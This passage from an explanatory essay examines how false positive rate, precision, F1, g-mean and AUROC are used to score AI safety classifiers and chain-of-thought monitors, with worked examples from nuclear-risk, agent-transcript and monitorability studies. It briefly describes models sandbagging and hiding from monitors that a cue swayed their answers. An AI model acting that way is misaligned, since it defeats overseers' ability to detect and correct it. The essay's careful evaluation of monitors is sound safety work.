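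On the other hand, the benign prompts were probably hard negatives, because the test was meant to separate harmless nuclear conversations from harmful ones. Suppose one in 1,000 benign conversations is about nuclear topics and the classifier flags none of the others. An FPR of 3.7% on the nuclear conversations would then mean an FPR of only 0.0037% on all benign traffic. The test may therefore be better evidence about the total number of false positives than about how often the classifier would interrupt a nuclear engineer.

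Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, and it produced false positives. Events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic says a second step, called hierarchical summarization, corrected these errors. This step reviews several flagged conversations together, and the extra context showed that the news conversations were harmless.

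This is a reasonable design. If a second step clears 90% of false positives and keeps every true one, a classifier with an FPR of 0.1% performs like one with an FPR of 0.01%. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, its precision rises from 9% to 49%. But a second step can also clear a harmful conversation, so its recall needs testing too. Anthropic reports, as evidence that the classifier works in deployment, that it caught deliberately harmful prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging about recall, but Anthropic doesn't give a flag rate or precision from which to estimate the FPR.

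The news conversations also show that false positives can come in bursts. A rate measured on transcripts from a quiet month may be much too low for the week of a nuclear crisis, even if the tester used tens of thousands of them.

False negatives and false positives are easy to confuse in press coverage. The classifier failed to flag 5.2% of harmful prompts, but Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first described the 5.2% as benign conversations labelled harmful, and was later corrected. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, a 5.2% FPR would produce about 52,000 false positives per million conversations and at most 100 correct flags, so about 99.8% of the flags would be wrong.

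### F1 and guards that rarely flag

Once a test set contains both positive and benign transcripts, F1 no longer depends on recall alone. It does depend on the mix. If π is the share of the test set that is positive, then

F1 = 2π × TPR / (π × (1 + TPR) + (1 − π) × FPR)

For a classifier that flags everything, TPR and FPR are both 1, and F1 simplifies to 2π / (1 + π). Its F1 is 0.95 if 90% of the test set is positive, 0.67 if half of it is, and 0.02 if 1% of it is. On the nuclear test set, its F1 would have been about 0.84.

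Real classifiers come close to this. In *HazardAuditor*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared their classifier of agent transcripts with many others on several benchmarks. The table shows four of the results on R-Judge, where about 53% of the transcripts are positive, and adds a hypothetical classifier that flags everything. The paper doesn't list the FPRs, but they follow from the precision, recall and accuracy it reports. The last column is the g-mean, √(TPR × (1 − FPR)).

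| Classifier | Precision | Recall | FPR | F1 | g-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 53% | 100% | 100% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.3% | 100% | 98% | 0.695 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.5% | 56.7% | 18% | 0.655 | 0.68 |
| ShieldGemma-27B | 100% | 1.0% | 0% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| AgentDoG-Qwen2.5-7B | 88.2% | 97.3% | 15% | 0.925 | 0.91 |

Llama3.1-8B flags nearly every transcript, yet it has a higher F1 than Qwen2.5-7B, which does distinguish harmful runs from safe ones. Llama also has a higher F1 than eight of the eleven specialised guard models in the comparison. The g-mean ranks Qwen above Llama, which makes much more sense.

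ShieldGemma-27B, by contrast, had 100% precision but caught only 1% of the harmful transcripts in R-Judge. R-Judge has fewer than 600 transcripts, so this is about three correct flags. By the rule for clean results, the true precision could be as low as 37% with so small a sample. Another guard, Qwen3-Guard, had 100% precision and 10.8% recall on the benchmark ATBench, but its precision on R-Judge was only 25.4%. Feng, Lin and colleagues conclude that high precision is not enough to show that a guard covers unsafe behaviour.

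F1 does penalise ShieldGemma heavily for the transcripts it misses. F1 also compares false positives with true positives, which is how a reviewer encounters them. If the test set has the same prevalence as the traffic, or the tester recalculates F1 for that prevalence, small changes in a low FPR change F1 a lot. But an F1 from a half-positive benchmark is misleading when quoted as if it described deployment.

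### The g-mean and the monitorability debate

Researchers argued over these scores in work on chain-of-thought monitoring, where a classifier checks the reasoning a model writes before answering for signs of misbehaviour. They want to measure each model's monitorability, which is how well a classifier can predict the model's behaviour from its reasoning. Models misbehave at different rates, so the share of positive transcripts differs between models, and this affects F1.

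The blog post *CoT monitorability* illustrates this with five imaginary models. The classifier has 99% recall and a 1% FPR on all of them, so they are equally monitorable. But F1 is 0.99 for a model that misbehaves 90% of the time and 0.66 for one that misbehaves 1% of the time. (The post gives 0.33 for the second model, but its own formula gives 0.66.) A reader comparing F1 scores would conclude that the best-behaved model was the hardest to monitor. The g-mean is 0.99 for all five.

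OpenAI's researchers prefer g-mean² (the square of the g-mean), which equals TPR × (1 − FPR). In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released their code for it in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. They said that OpenAI would publish monitorability results in its reasoning models' system cards as long as this kind of monitoring remains important to its safety strategy.

The g-mean is zero for a classifier that flags everything or nothing. It is undefined when a test contains only one class, so such a test can't be included in an average unnoticed. *OwlSight* (2026), which introduces a classifier of written reasoning, therefore reports no g-mean² for any part of its evaluation that contains only one class.

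Its weakness is that it treats a given FPR the same no matter how rare the harm is. The next table compares four classifiers on a test set that is half positive and at a prevalence of one in 10,000.

| Recall | FPR | g-mean | F1, half positive | Precision, 1 in 10,000 | F1, 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 0.970 | 0.969 | 0.9% | 0.02 |
| 95% | 0.01% | 0.975 | 0.974 | 49% | 0.64 |
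| 64% | 0% | 0.800 | 0.780 | 100% | 0.78 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.04% | 0.001 |

The first two classifiers have almost the same g-mean, although the first would give reviewers a hundred times as many false positives. *CoT monitorability* acknowledges that the last two tie, and objects that a classifier that misses 36% of misbehaviour could be unacceptable in a safety-critical setting. That is true, but when harm is rare, the other classifier in the tie is worse, because in a million transcripts it would catch 16 more harmful ones and wrongly flag about 200,000.

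A useful classifier can also have a low g-mean. A classifier that flags transcripts at random with probability q has a g-mean² of q × (1 − q), which is never more than 0.25, so Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues shade scores below 0.25 in their charts as below chance. But a classifier with 20% recall and no false positives has a g-mean² of 0.20, and it might be very useful to an operator looking for rare misuse.

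Prevalence doesn't affect the g-mean on average, but it does affect how reliable the g-mean is. Guan and colleagues don't report a score for certain tests with fewer than three positive instances. Three is still very few, since a classifier that catches all three could have a true recall of only 37%. They also found that an apparent fall in g-mean² during one model's training was due to noise. The test was meant to measure how well a classifier detected sandbagging, but late in training the model had mostly stopped sandbagging on those problems, and some of its ordinary mistakes were counted as positives. When they tightened the rule for including a problem, too few problems remained to report a score.

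Some of these tests calculate the recall in the formula without a label for each transcript. The tester adds a cue to a question, such as a hint that the answer is B, and the classifier judges from the reasoning whether the cue influenced the answer. If the model chooses B 30% of the time without the cue and 60% of the time with it, at least half of the B answers given with the cue must be due to it, but nobody can tell which ones. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* explains that a classifier gets the maximum recall score if it flags at least half of these answers. A g-mean² from such a test isn't comparable with one from a test in which every transcript has its own label.

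In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) instead chose recall as their main score. They added irrelevant details to requests, such as a remark about an airline's treatment of its workers, and measured how often a classifier detected the influence when the detail changed the model's answer. When the request told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so, the classifier detected the influence in 60% to 94% of cases. When the detail was only a casual aside, recall was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four kinds of task.

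They also report g-mean², which makes gaps in recall look smaller. If the FPR is 30% in both conditions, for instance, a 40-point gap in recall becomes a 28-point gap in g-mean². Recall is the clearer score for their question if the FPR is similar in both conditions, but readers need more than a handful of benign cases to check that. If there were only 15 and the classifier flagged all of them, the 95% interval for the FPR would run from about 80% to 100%.

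### AUROC and recall at a fixed false positive rate

F1 and the g-mean measure performance at a single threshold, so AUROC, which measures how well the classifier ranks transcripts across all thresholds, is useful when the tester doesn't yet know which threshold an operator will choose. AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, and a classifier that gives every transcript the same score gets 0.5. It requires graded scores, so Ivanova and colleagues had to leave yes-or-no classifiers out of their AUROC comparison.

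A classifier can have a good AUROC but a very bad default threshold. To make their classifier faster, Feng, Lin and colleagues tried replacing its written analysis with small models that read its internal state. The one with the best AUROC, 0.907, caught 98% of unsafe transcripts but wrongly flagged 68% of safe ones at its default threshold. Another had an AUROC of 0.893 and an FPR of 59%. AUROC was useful here because it showed that a classifier with such a high FPR might still work well at a different threshold.

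For rare harms, however, most of the thresholds that go into AUROC are irrelevant. A classifier that ranks every harmful transcript above 90% of the benign ones and below the other 10% has an AUROC of 0.90, but it catches nothing at any FPR below 10%. A second classifier ranks half of the harmful transcripts above every benign one and scatters the rest at random among the benign transcripts. Its AUROC is only 0.75, but it catches half of the harmful transcripts with no false positives. The second is the better choice for an operator who can tolerate an FPR of at most 0.01%.

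Recall at a fixed FPR makes this difference obvious. Karne used this score with the WildChat and LMSYS-Chat pools. It is the best single score for choosing between classifiers of rare harm if the operator fixes the FPR at a rate it can tolerate. However, the score depends on the benign pool and gives little indication of how the classifiers would compare at another FPR.

Setting a threshold for a very low FPR also requires many benign transcripts. In a pool of 10,000, the threshold for an FPR of 1% lies below the 100 highest scores, so removing a few transcripts would barely move it. The threshold for 0.01% lies below only the highest score, so one odd or mislabelled transcript could raise it enough to sharply reduce recall. A pool without such a transcript would give a threshold that was far too low. With only a few hundred benign transcripts, the tester can't set a threshold for 0.01%.

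The tester should also measure the FPR on benign transcripts that played no part in setting the threshold. *OwlSight* chooses its threshold on separate validation data and keeps it fixed for the test, which is good practice. But it chooses the threshold with the highest average of recall and 1 − FPR, so it would choose a threshold that raised recall by two percentage points even if it also raised the FPR by one. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, that change would add two correct flags and about 10,000 false positives per million transcripts.

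Whichever score testers put first, they should also report the number of positive and benign transcripts, how many of each the classifier flagged at the stated threshold, and how many independent groups the transcripts came from. Readers can then put an interval around the FPR and calculate precision for any prevalence. The nuclear classifier's "zero false positives" would have been much easier to interpret as "0 of 81", if those were the counts.
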